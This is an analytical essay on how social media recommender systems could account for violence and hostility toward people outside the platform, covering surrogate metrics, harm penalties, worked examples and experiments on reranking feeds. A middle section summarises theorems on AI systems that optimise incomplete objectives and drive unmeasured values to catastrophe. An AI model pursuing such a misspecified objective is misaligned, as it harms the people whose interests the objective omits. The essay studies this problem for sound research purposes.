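Comparability is easily lost because companies try to improve whatever they measure. One expert quoted by Sigerson and colleagues described how a company might find that people who are active on day 7 are usually still active on day 60, and start sending everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but it would no longer be a good predictor of activity on day 60. A platform that had to reduce hostility scores might similarly find ways to change the answers without changing how people behave.

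Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a company has to run at least some long experiments that measure the final outcome in order to validate a surrogate. For retention this is expensive but possible. For violence it means running the experiments that the surrogate was supposed to replace. Researchers could test whether hostility predicts more common offences, such as threats or vandalism, and then assume that the same relationship holds for killings. That is a big assumption, but hostility would probably still be a better guide than retention.

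Attitudes are also hard to shift in a test. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. To detect a shift of 0.01 standard deviations, a company would need about 157,000 answers per group. What people see is easier to change and measure, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out, but it is less directly connected to violence than attitudes are. Companies are therefore likely to have good data on how much hateful material people see, weaker data on how hostile it makes them, and almost none on whom those people hurt.

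### Treating harm as a public health problem

Lubin and Gilbert propose measuring the health of whole groups. They distinguish acute harms, which one person or system inflicts on someone through a particular act, from structural harms, which build up in a population through repeated exposure. To measure structural harms, they would add short survey questions about mental health and social trust to platforms' A/B tests and holdouts. A standard trust question is whether "most people can be trusted" or "you can't be too careful".

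Under one rough proposal, platforms with more than 50 million monthly users would face enforceable quarterly assessments. Individual changes wouldn't have to pass an assessment, but their combined effect couldn't make the population worse off. If a comparison with a holdout of the whole product showed harm, the company would have to return to the last version it had tested.

The trust question matters for third parties because people who stop trusting strangers may treat them worse. But only users answer it, and Lubin and Gilbert accept that their method doesn't suit groups linked to violent extremism, whose members are unlikely to take part. They would leave extreme cases to content moderation, although they think protecting social trust could make radicalisation less likely.

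In *Social Media Harm Abatement*, a later proposal for court settlements, Lubin, Liu and colleagues (2025) add regular surveys by outside researchers, with extra participants from the groups most at risk. They argue that companies' own figures miss much of the harm. Facebook reported that 0.08% of views were of content that broke its rules on bullying, while 11% of 13-to-15-year-olds said in surveys that someone had bullied them in the past week. Both figures can be true, because 0.08% is one view in 1,250 and a teenager may see that many posts in a week. But the survey gives a much better idea of how many people the bullying reaches.

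These outside surveys would still go to people who use the platforms. In a regional experiment, researchers could instead ask a random sample of residents whether anyone had threatened or attacked them because of their race or religion in the past year. If 2% said yes, detecting a 10% change would take about 77,000 answers per group, and more to allow for differences between regions. The survey would be expensive, but it would cover people with no account and incidents that victims never reported to the police. It still couldn't detect a change in killings, because they are far too rare.

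## Can harm to third parties be written into the objective?

If a platform had a usable estimate of the harm each recommendation causes to third parties, adding it to the objective would take one line of algebra. It is less clear how well the resulting system would work, and there are several arguments that no formula could represent people outside the platform.

### A penalty or a limit

With R again standing for retention and H for harm to third parties, there are two standard ways to account for H. The platform can subtract a penalty,

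maximise R − λH

or it can set a limit,

maximise R, subject to H ≤ c.

The penalty weight λ is the amount of retention the platform will give up to avoid one unit of predicted harm. If R counts return visits and H counts assaults, λ = 50,000 means the platform will give up as many as 50,000 visits to prevent one assault. In the feed, each item's score becomes r − λh, where r is the item's predicted contribution to the viewer's retention and h is the predicted harm to others from showing it to that viewer.

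A limit implies a value of λ. Suppose the limit is 100 assaults a year, and the platform could gain 50,000 visits by raising it to 101. By keeping the limit at 100, the platform gives up 50,000 visits to avoid one more assault, so its λ is about 50,000, even if nobody at the company has calculated it. If harm would have stayed below 100 anyway, the limit doesn't reduce visits and λ is zero. When a platform has only a few very different rankings to choose from, a limit may correspond to no single λ, but the match is close when the platform can make many small adjustments, as it can with a feed.

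The two forms respond differently when hateful posts become much more common, as they may after a terrorist attack. A platform with a fixed λ is still willing to give up only the same amount of retention to avoid each unit of harm, so total harm may rise. A platform with a fixed limit has to demote more posts to stay within it, which raises its implied λ.

Companies already use both forms for other purposes. According to Cunningham, they often set goals and "guardrails" for particular measures, but treat them as flexible. In *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (2023), Cai, Xue and colleagues describe a system at Kuaishou that maximises watch time while aiming to keep likes, follows and shares from falling too low. Searching for the right λ for each signal was slow, so they used the same value for all of them. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video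 Recommendation* (2022) describes a similar method, also with a fixed λ, because the limit was hard to set in practice.

Cai and colleagues also found that when they combined frequent and rare signals in one reward, the frequent ones outweighed the rare ones, so they trained a separate model to predict each signal. Sharing was rare enough to cause this problem, since someone may watch dozens of videos without sharing any. Violence is far rarer, so a harm term would need its own model.

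A platform can include harm to third parties when it trains the ranking model, weigh harm when it decides which new version to launch, or adjust the scores for harm when it assembles each feed. Stray and colleagues distinguish these three points for values in general.

### A worked example

Suppose every item in a large pool has a retentiveness r and a harm h. Both follow a standard normal distribution, so each has an average of 0 and is measured in standard deviations. Their correlation is 0.2, so more harmful items tend to be slightly better at bringing people back. The system shows the top 10% of items.

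If the system ranks by retentiveness alone, the items it shows have a mean retentiveness of 1.755, the average of the top tenth of a normal distribution. Their mean harm is 0.2 × 1.755, or about 0.35 above the pool. If it ranks by r − λh instead, the averages are

mean retentiveness = 1.755 × (1 − 0.2λ) / √(1 − 0.4λ + λ²)

mean harm = 1.755 × (0.2 − λ) / √(1 − 0.4λ + λ²)

| Penalty weight λ | Mean retentiveness | Mean harm |
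|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.755 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 1.746 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 1.720 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.541 | −0.51 |
| 1 | 1.110 | −1.11 |

Setting λ to 0.1 removes half of the excess harm, and the platform loses 0.5% of what it gained by ranking for retention. At λ = 0.2, the excess harm disappears and the loss is only 2%. Each further reduction in harm gives up more of the gain, and at λ = 1 the loss is 37%. The same table also applies to limits on harm. A platform that capped mean harm at 0.18 would end up with the same feed as one that set λ to 0.1.

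Zero in the last column means the items shown are as harmful as the average item in the pool, which may still be quite harmful. The correlation of 0.2 is also invented, and the evidence on how sensitive content affects retention was mixed. If the true correlation is zero, ranking by retentiveness adds no harm, and if it is larger than 0.2, removing the added harm means giving up more retention.

### What the example assumes away

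The example assumes that the platform knows exactly how harmful each item is. If the platform can only predict harm, and its errors are unrelated to how well an item retains users, it has to penalise predicted harm more heavily to achieve the same reduction in harm. It also demotes many harmless items by mistake.

| Correlation between predicted and actual harm | Retentiveness lost by removing the excess harm |
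|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 8% |
| 0.3 | 18% |
| 0.1 | 57% |

More generally, Cunningham argues that a better classifier widens the range of outcomes a platform can achieve. Here, the accuracy of the prediction determines whether protecting third parties reduces retention slightly or severely.

Harm also doesn't follow a normal distribution. In the example, nearly every item is a little more or less harmful than average, so the system can reduce harm by making small changes throughout the feed. Serious violence probably comes from a few pairings of viewer and item. Suppose a million people watch a video and it helps push one of them towards an attack. If the platform can predict harm only for the video as a whole, it has to demote the video for everyone, including the 999,999 who would have hurt nobody. If it could narrow the risk to a group of 1,000 viewers, it could stop recommending the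 video to them and keep recommending it to the other 99.9%.

The example also gives each item a fixed harm, whatever the viewer has seen before. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024), by Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, shows how misleading this can be. In their model, the platform never recommends harmful items, but a user who rejects its recommendations may find some elsewhere. The platform maximises

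p(click) − λ × p(harm)

and the probability of harm is

p(harm) = (1 − p(click)) × k

where k is the chance that somebody who looks elsewhere picks something harmful. If the user's tastes never change, k is constant, and the platform reduces harm simply by getting more clicks. The best policy is then the same for every λ, so a company could add a harm penalty and continue to maximise clicks exactly as before.

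When tastes drift towards whatever the user consumes, recommendations also change k, and λ starts to matter. Chee and colleagues prove that an obvious method, which alternates between choosing the best recommendations for the user's current tastes and updating those tastes, can be arbitrarily far from the best policy. They then used film ratings and simulated changes in taste to test a method that accounts for the drift. They counted a film as harmful if it had the most severe parental rating for violence, nudity or another category. For science fiction, their method had a 3.7% probability of a harmful choice and an 81% probability of a click, compared with 5.4% and 75% for a policy that treated tastes as fixed.

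It is encouraging that the simulated platform both reduced harm and gained clicks. But the harm was a user's choice of film, which the researchers could look up. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) notes that measuring any objective beyond engagement requires extra data, and the data it supplies concern people's unwanted exposure to sensitive content. Data on harm to third parties would have to come from outside the platform.

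### What happens when an objective leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem about objectives that omit something people value. It describes the world by L attributes, and people want more of each. Resources are limited, so increasing one attribute eventually means reducing another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. A machine receives an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and it changes the world until that objective is as high as possible.

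Their example is a recommender system. The designer cares about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). The total value is A + B + C + D, and the resource limit is

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100.

The best possible outcome is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the system starts with A = 3, B = 4, C = 5 and D = 7, a total of 19, and its objective is A + B because those are easier to measure. It will end with A and B at about 7.1 and C and D at zero. The objective will have doubled from 7 to 14.1, while the total will have fallen from 19 to 14.1.

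The reasoning behind the general result is short. If an omitted attribute is above its floor, the machine can reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in its objective, and score higher. So if it settles anywhere, every omitted attribute is at its floor. The main theorem adds that total value will fall below any level you care to name, under these conditions:

- Going too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every level u, the set of feasible states worth at least u is compact.)
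- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.
- The machine optimises completely.

In the recommender example, the damage stops at 14.1 because pushing diversity or well-being below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them. The theorem's losses are unlimited only if attributes can keep falling and keep freeing resources as they fall.

Those conditions hold only partly for a feed. A retention objective omits outsiders' safety, and screen space is limited. But the theorem also assumes that making outsiders less safe always frees something that can increase the objective. Replacing a peaceful post with a hateful one frees no space, and it increases retention only if the viewer is more likely to return for the hateful one. A single victim can lose everything, but total harm also depends on which posts exist and what viewers are willing to do. A feed also selects from existing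 posts using noisy predictions, so its optimisation is far from complete.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, supports this last distinction. They prove that, under their conditions, a fixed objective based only on outcomes leads to catastrophe if the system pursuing it is capable enough. Under the same conditions, random or simple behaviour is safe, and a system with suitably limited capabilities produces valuable results. So an incomplete objective that is tolerable in a weak recommender can be dangerous in a much stronger one.

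The worked example shows a mild version of this. A system that ranks by retentiveness and shows the top 10% of items adds 0.35 to mean harm. If it shows only the top 1%, which is closer to X's 35 posts out of a few thousand, it adds 0.53. Harm rises as the selection gets stricter, but it doesn't reach its worst possible value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. One is to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any increase in the objective is a real improvement. The other is to keep revising the objective to cover whichever attributes people care about most at the time. The second requires them to assume that the machine doesn't waste resources. Without that assumption, the only policy certain to avoid a loss is to switch the machine off immediately. Whoever revises a platform's weights also has to notice the damage before it goes too far, and some harm takes years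 to appear.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) reports Neth's objection that the theorem considers only objectives that leave out some attributes entirely. An objective might instead include everything in a simplified form, as R − λH would. The paper finds conditions under which even an objective that responds to every attribute can be catastrophic. It also uses a simpler model to show that one mistake can be enough. In the example, a machine controls two switches at a railway junction and values three of the four settings correctly, but gives the highest value to the setting that makes the trains crash. These results show that such objectives exist, but not how likely a designer is to choose one.

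In the worked example, getting λ wrong is much less dangerous. Suppose the right weight is 0.5, so that the value of a feed to society is r − 0.5h. Ignoring harm gives a value of 1.58, a weight of 0.2 gives 1.72, the right weight gives 1.80, and a weight of 1 gives 1.67. Any weight between 0 and 1.2 is better than ignoring harm. Errors matter less here because the example contains no option like the train crash, a rare choice that scores well on a slightly wrong objective and is terrible in reality. A real pool of posts might contain a few, which is a reason to combine a penalty with a filter for the worst material.

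### Agents that weigh their effects on others

AI safety researchers have studied a similar problem in robots, which may break things on the way to a goal. One common approach subtracts a penalty for side effects:

reward − β × (difference between the actual state and a baseline state)

The baseline might be how things were at the start, or how they would be if the robot had done nothing. Researchers have often measured the difference from this baseline by what the robot itself could still do afterwards. If it smashes a vase, for example, it can never again reach a state with an intact vase.

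That measure wouldn't work for a recommender. After a shooting, a platform can recommend all the videos it could recommend before, so the penalty would be close to zero. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, quote an earlier paper by Amodei and colleagues which argued that side effects are only a stand-in for harm to others: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." They therefore add other people's welfare to the reward directly. In outline, the agent maximises

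α₁ × (its own reward) + α₂ × (the expected future welfare of others)

They call α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients". If α₁ is 1, then α₂ has the same role as λ.

In one of their experiments, two agents in a simple grid world each need the same key to build a box. When α₂ is zero, the first agent leaves with the key, scoring −24 while the other scores −123. Returning the key would lower its score by 1 point and raise the other agent's by 90, so it returns the key as soon as α₂ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. When α₂ is above 1, it lets the other agent use the key first, and the scores become −33 and −25, the same combined total as when it only returned the key. Most of the benefit came at a very low weight because the first agent could prevent a large harm by giving up very little.

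Giving one person a high weight can harm others. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024), by Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, retells another of the 2021 examples, in which the shortest path to an exit crosses Alice's flowerbed. An agent that ignores Alice tramples the flowers, and one that gives her a weight of 1 walks around them. With a weight of 10, the agent gives up 50 points to build a fence, which also forces a third person, Bob, to take the longer route. A recommender with a very large λ might similarly hide a lot of harmless material from people who would have enjoyed it.

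Alamdari and colleagues propose two other ways to count welfare. The agent can consider only the worst case, or it can lose reward for making people worse off without gaining any for making them better off. The worst-case rule would leave a large platform with very little it could recommend, since almost any video could provoke somebody to do harm. The second rule suits third parties better because a benefit to one outsider can't cancel an injury to another. The platform's own gain in retention can still outweigh the injury if λ is small.

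These agents start with information about other people's welfare that a platform would have to gather. Alamdari and colleagues say they have not addressed how to obtain it, and that different people's rewards may be on very different scales.

### Arguments that representation is impossible

**Third parties supply no preference data.** This is a serious obstacle to personalisation, but a platform can penalise some harms without knowing each person's tastes. It can assume, for example, that almost nobody wants to be attacked. A navigation app could subtract a fixed amount from its objective for every car it sends down a residential street without knowing who lives there. The platform does need evidence about which recommendations lead to harm, and for rare violence that evidence is very hard to get. Preferences matter more for milder harms. People disagree about whether a cruel joke about their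 religion is an injury or a normal part of public life, so somebody would have to ask them.

**A free human decision intervenes.** The viewer decides to commit the attack, and most people who see the same videos harm no one. But retention also depends on free decisions. Nobody forces a user to open an app the next morning, yet platforms estimate how a recommendation changes the chance that he will and choose recommendations accordingly. The corresponding quantity for harm is

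h = L × [p(attack if shown) − p(attack if not shown)]

where L is the harm an attack would do. The difference can be above zero even though the attacker is fully responsible for what he does. The formula also deals with people who would have found the same material elsewhere, because for them the two probabilities are nearly equal. Chee and colleagues model harm in this way, as something the user chooses and the recommender makes more or less likely.

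The objection is stronger as a point about fairness. As with a list of predicted attackers, the platform would restrict what many people see even though they will never hurt anyone.

**Deaths and viewing time have no common unit.** Many people find it offensive to ask how many hours of video are worth a life, but a platform can't avoid the comparison. Leaving out λ, the weight on harm, is the same as setting it to zero. Making λ infinite would empty the feed, because almost every recommendation has some tiny chance of contributing to a death.

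Any decision in between implies a judgement about how many visits preventing a death is worth. Suppose a platform has 100 million visits a day and rejects a change that would prevent one death a year but lose 0.1% of visits. The change would lose 36.5 million visits a year, or about 700 years of viewing at ten minutes a visit. By rejecting it, the company has valued preventing a death at less than those visits. Many governments put a standard monetary value on preventing a death when they decide whether to make a road safer, and a platform could use such a figure. Someone would then have to put a monetary value on a return visit, which may be worth a different amount to the company than to the viewer.

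A limit may be easier to defend in public than an explicit exchange rate, although it implies one. Some people will object that safety is a right, which nobody should trade for entertainment. That view supports a strict limit on avoidable risk, but the platform would still have to work out which risks are avoidable and estimate the harm. In the worked example, λ could be wrong by a factor of two and still be better than no λ.

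The objections leave open the possibility of writing harm to third parties into the objective, but they show that two kinds of numbers are missing. Researchers could in principle discover how much a recommendation changes the risk of an attack, but no experiment can determine how much retention a platform should give up to prevent one.

### Who speaks for people outside the platform?

Someone has to define harm and decide how much weight to give it, and that person's interests may differ from those of the people at risk. According to *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025), engineers and managers usually choose the goals, and users take part mainly as test subjects whose behaviour shows whether a design has worked. Other people's interests usually enter only as the designers imagine them.

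Research on multi-stakeholder recommendation tries to include more groups. Burke and colleagues use the term "downstream" for people affected by users' choices, such as children whose teacher picks books from a recommended list. Someone attacked by a radicalised viewer also fits this description. Ekstrand and colleagues add the "subjects" of an item, such as a community that a news story describes. They want all these groups to help design the system and decide how to evaluate it.

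Stray and colleagues describe a food donation service that did something like this when deciding which recipient should get each donation. Volunteer drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped build a model of their own preferences, and the system then counted each model's output as a vote on every decision. The researchers who built the new system reported that it distributed food better and that people thought it was fairer.

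The voting method was a Borda count, which gives each option points according to how each voter ranks it. Suppose four groups use it to choose between no penalty for harm, a moderate penalty and a strong one, with 2 points for a first choice and 1 for a second.

| Group | No penalty | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Creators | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Advertisers | 0 | 2 | 1 |
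| Outsiders | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 5 | 3 |

The moderate penalty wins by one point. Without the outsiders, it would tie with the option of no penalty, so a single vote is enough to change the result in this example. But a Borda count ignores how much each group could lose, even though the outsiders might lose their lives and the viewers only a little entertainment. Alamdari and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the groups that would be worst off, which would help if someone can compare the groups' losses.

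Representatives for outsiders are also harder to find than representatives for a food charity's drivers. Almost anyone could be the victim of a violent stranger, and most people don't know they are at risk. The obvious candidates are organisations that represent frequent targets, such as mosques, synagogues and refugee groups. They know a lot about threats and harassment, but they may disagree, and some might use a harm penalty to suppress criticism as well as hatred. A randomly chosen panel of residents would be harder for interest groups to control but would know less.

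Public authorities can also represent outsiders. In Burke and colleagues' example of job recommendations, agencies that enforce anti-discrimination laws can impose requirements on the platform. Burke and colleagues also point out that an evaluation can cover a group's interests even if the algorithm's objective doesn't. An outside body could therefore measure harm to third parties and publish the results before anyone had agreed on λ.

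## Which substitutes for the harm have been tried, and what did they do?

Because nobody can score a post by the injuries it will later cause, platforms and researchers can instead score its wording, its author or the range of people who like it, and use that score in place of the predicted harm h when they rank by r − λh. They have tried several such proxies on real feeds, and some tests also measured how much the change reduced use of the platform.

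### Demoting borderline videos

In January 2019 YouTube announced it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules. Its examples included videos promoting a phony miracle cure for a serious illness and videos claiming the earth is flat. The videos stayed on the site, and people could still search for them or subscribe to the channels that made them.

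Demotion on this scale needs a classifier, a program that learns from examples people have labelled to estimate the probability that a new item belongs to a category. The recommender lowers the score of any item for which this probability is high.

YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* reported that by June, watch time of such videos from recommendations had fallen by more than 50% in the United States. In December, *The Four Rs of Responsibility* (2019) reported more than 30 changes since January and an average drop of 70%. An undated YouTube guide adds that the 70% applies to recommended videos from channels the viewer did not subscribe to. The guide presents the 2019 changes as the company's way of protecting viewers from harmful recommendations.

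These figures mainly confirm that YouTube did what it had announced. If a site stops recommending a kind of video, people will watch less of it through recommendations. If such recommendations had accounted for 40% of all viewing of borderline videos, a 70% drop in that viewing would have reduced the total by 28%, or by less if some viewers found the videos another way. Chen and colleagues recorded viewing of extremist channels in 2020, and most of it was by subscribers.

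None of the figures measure return visits, so they don't show how the policy affected user retention. YouTube's examples are also a poor match for harm to third parties, because a false cure mostly hurts the person who takes it and a belief in a flat earth hardly hurts anyone.

Text classifiers for toxicity come closer to measuring harm to others. In a browser experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, hiding everything above a toxicity threshold reduced time on Facebook by 9%. The researchers roughly estimate that this also cost Facebook and Twitter $440 in advertising across all participants. But a single toxicity score doesn't separate hate from profanity. In their survey experiment, people found a hateful post less entertaining than a similar neutral one, but a profane post more entertaining. A platform that demotes profane posts along with hateful ones will therefore lose some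 harmless entertainment, and some of the retention it brings, with no benefit to third parties.

### Turning a survey scale into a ranking score

Facebook has asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, but surveys reach too few people to cover every post. Language models can rate posts without surveying users. In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) turned an existing survey scale from political science into instructions for a model. They call the result a societal objective function.

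Their scale covers eight "anti-democratic attitudes":

- partisan animosity, meaning hostility towards the other party and its supporters
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- a wish to keep one's distance from the other side
- biased judgement of politically charged facts

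The model rates how strongly a post promotes each of eight attitudes, and the sum of these ratings is the post's score. The ranking then moves posts with high scores down the feed.

Jia and colleagues first tested the idea with human ratings. They showed 1,380 Democrats and Republicans different versions of a prepared political feed, or no feed. Moving the high-scoring posts down reduced partisan animosity by 0.25 standard deviations compared with a feed ranked by engagement, and replacing them reduced it by 0.20. Neither change reduced engagement or made people rate the feed worse, and people did not see either as a threat to free speech. The researchers then had GPT-4 rate the posts. Its scores correlated at 0.75 with the human ones, and in a new experiment with 558 people the reduction in animosity was again 0.25.

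These are large effects for a change in ranking. But participants spent only one session reading a feed that researchers had prepared, and they answered the questions shortly afterwards. Although the number of likes did not change, that is weak evidence about whether people would come back the next week.

### The same scale on people's own feeds

Some of the same researchers then applied the scale to posts on X. For *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 Americans during the 2024 presidential campaign. A browser extension intercepted each person's "For You" feed and sent it to a language model, which counted how many of the eight attitudes each political post expressed. The study classed posts with four or more as hostile.

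In the preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) report that hostile posts made up about 10.6% of what people saw before the intervention. After three days of normal use, the extension altered the treated participants' feeds for a week. One experiment, with 727 people, pushed hostile posts far down the feed, and the treated group saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. The other, with 529 people, added hostile posts, and the treated group saw 23% more than the control group.

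Participants rated the other party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers compare each shift to about three years of change in American attitudes. People who saw fewer hostile posts also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, but this effect had faded by the final survey.

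Oddly, adding a few hostile posts had as large an effect as removing nearly all of them, possibly because the added posts were nastier. ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* notes that they scored higher on the hostility scale. The confidence intervals are also wide enough for the true effects to differ a good deal. Nobody knows whether the effects last. Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, a psychologist outside the team, said in Scientific American's *Algorithms really do create political polarization* that they might fade or build up over time.

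Reports differ on whether the cleaner feed reduced use of X. In the preprint, people with the cleaner feed opened X 1.49 times a day and the control group 1.53 times, and neither that difference nor the one in time spent was statistically significant. According to ScienceBlog's report on the published version, people with cleaner feeds spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts, though they reacted to a slightly higher share of what they saw. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also reports less time and fewer likes. Both versions of the paper describe the same 1,256 people, so the discrepancy probably comes from the analysis. A modest drop in use seems likely, but one week is too short to show the effect on retention.

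In the preprint, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. A platform might therefore lose little engagement by replacing hostile political posts with moderate ones.

The score has two gaps as a measure of danger to other people. First, a post needs four of the eight attitudes to count as hostile, so a short message that only cheers an attack could score one or two and keep its place in the feed. Second, the scale concerns hostility between political parties. The Buffalo attacker chose his victims because they were Black, and a post can express that hatred without mentioning either party.

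### Rewarding approval from both sides

A platform can also promote posts that help people get along. Bridging means ranking items higher when people from opposed groups both approve of them. If a and b are the shares of two groups who approve of a post, a simple bridging score is

bridging score = the smaller of a and b

Suppose 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans like one post, while 45% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans like another. If the groups are the same size, the first post has the higher average approval, 50% against 42.5%. But its bridging score is only 10%, while the second post's is 40%, so a bridging system ranks the second post higher.

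X uses bridging in Community Notes, which lets users attach corrections to posts, and Meta has used it as one signal in ranking comments. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024) reports that bridging has had varying success at X and at Polis, a public consultation tool. The paper's own experiment used classifiers to rank constructive and curious comments higher, and people found the discussion more respectful, trustworthy and interesting.

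Bridging can miss harm to people outside the groups it compares. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans approve of a post that mocks a small immigrant community, but only 2% of that community does. With the two parties as the only groups, the post's score is the lower figure, 55%, which is excellent. If the community counts as a third group, the score falls to 2%. The score depends on which groups the designers include, and people without an account cannot approve or disapprove of posts.

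### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The largest public test of such rankings is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the six-month study that found mixed effects on time spent. Stray and colleagues picked three algorithms through a competition, added two of their own, and ran all five in a browser extension. The effects below are on a polarisation index, which compares how people feel about their own party and the other one.

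| Ranking | What it did to the feed | Effect on polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments whose wording showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defy expectations of Democrats and Republicans | Not significant |
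| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts about politics or society with ones that both parties would probably value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible sources with varied politics | −0.044 |

The second ranking combined three scores from Perspective, a widely used set of text classifiers made by Jigsaw, a unit of Google:

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

Persuasion here covers divisive rhetoric such as moral outrage. Suppose a calm post scores 0.6 for bridging and 0.1 for each of the others, for a total of 0.5. A more thoughtful but furious post might score 0.7 for bridging, 0.6 for persuasion and 0.4 for toxicity. Its total would be 0.2, so it would rank lower.

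Across all five rankings, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On the feeling thermometer, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees, about as much as it grows on average in two and a half years in the United States. People became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. Their agreement that most people can be trusted also rose slightly, by 1.7 points out of 100.

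Under four of the five rankings, as on average, people spent less time on Facebook and Reddit and more on X. Diverse Approval significantly reduced time on X and had no significant effect on the other two platforms. The team headed its summary *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, which is a fair description of the results on X but less so of those on Facebook and Reddit. These figures measure minutes rather than return visits, but they are the best public evidence on how these substitutes affect engagement, because six months is long enough for most users to adjust to a new ranking.

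Users also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of the decline, perhaps because bad news is unpleasant and because both rankings added posts from accounts people had not chosen to follow. The ranking that demoted toxic posts did not significantly worsen people's experiences. It looks like the best of the five for a platform that wants less hostility with few drawbacks, although its effect on polarisation was not statistically distinguishable from the effect of Uprank Bridging alone.

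Only about 3,700 of the 9,386 participants answered the final survey, but dropouts did not differ noticeably between groups. Stray and colleagues expect a platform could achieve more than they did. The extension worked only on desktop computers, but most people scroll on their phones. It also left creators' incentives unchanged, whereas a platform that rewarded constructive posts for everyone might get more of them.

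### Turning down the most extreme accounts

A ranking can also use a post's author as the proxy for harm. Northwestern University's *Engagement-based algorithms amplify outrage and toxic political content* (2026) describes an experiment on Bluesky, a social network similar to X, that compared an engagement-based feed with a chronological one and with an algorithm the researchers call "diversified extremity". According to Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling*, this algorithm reduces the prominence of politically extreme accounts that an engagement-based feed would show far out of proportion to their share of users, and doesn't look for controversial posts or seek a range of political views.

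Both alternatives showed people less contentious content than the engagement-based feed did, and the new algorithm did so without harming users' overall experience. Users who enjoy a feed won't necessarily return to it, but the result agrees with the findings from X that a platform can cut a good deal of hostility without annoying its users.

This proxy avoids some arguments about what counts as hate, because it corrects an imbalance between accounts and doesn't require anyone to judge each post. It will miss danger from ordinary accounts, such as a false rumour about a crime by a refugee that starts with someone who has never posted about politics before.

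### When people learn what the score rewards

All these proxies are vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working well once people use it as a target. In 2016, after Jigsaw announced software for detecting online abuse, 4chan users began replacing racial slurs with the names of technology companies, including Google. A classifier trained on ordinary slurs would miss this abuse, even though the board's readers understood it.

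Engineers can retrain the classifier on the new words, but the people posting can change them again, and a platform can't demote every post that mentions Google. Meanwhile, the score becomes a worse guide to harm while the platform's own figures improve. In the worked example of a harm penalty, the platform gives up 8% of its gain from ranking for retention to remove the excess harm when the correlation between predicted and actual harm is 0.5. If the correlation drops to 0.3, it gives up 18%.

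A score can also measure the wrong thing before anyone tries to game it. Stray and colleagues had planned to reward nuance in two of their rankings, but dropped the nuance classifier after finding that it mostly responded to the length of a comment. If a platform had used it for a year, people who wanted attention would have learned to write longer comments, and the average nuance score would have risen without anybody becoming more thoughtful. The Diverse Approval ranking had a similar risk because it relied on a language model's predictions of what average Democrats and Republicans would value, which the researchers did not systematically check against real people.

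A platform can limit the problem by checking the results with a measure it doesn't use for ranking. For example, it could rank posts with a classifier and have people read a random sample each month. If the classifier's scores fall while the readers find as much hatred as before, authors have probably learned to evade the classifier. This check would still only measure what people post, so it couldn't show whether anyone was safer.

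### Demoting the wrong people

False alarms are a problem when classifying posts, as they are when predicting attackers. If 1% of posts are hateful, and a classifier catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the rest, more than two-thirds of the posts it demotes will be harmless.

Those mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly. A journalist who reports on a racist group has to describe what its members believe, and a woman who receives threats may post screenshots to warn others, so both use the same words as the abusers. A classifier may also learn from comments in which the word "Muslim" appears mostly in insults, and then give a high score to a Muslim describing her day. Stray and colleagues removed the classifiers for profanity, sexually explicit language and flirtation from one of their rankings because they flagged too many constructive comments.

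Google's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019) recognised this difficulty for removals, noting that some videos could stay up because they condemn or expose hate, or analyse current events. A classifier that reads only a video's title and transcript may not distinguish these videos from hateful ones, though a reviewer who watches the whole video usually can. Demotion is also easier to overlook than removal, because the video stays up but reaches fewer people.

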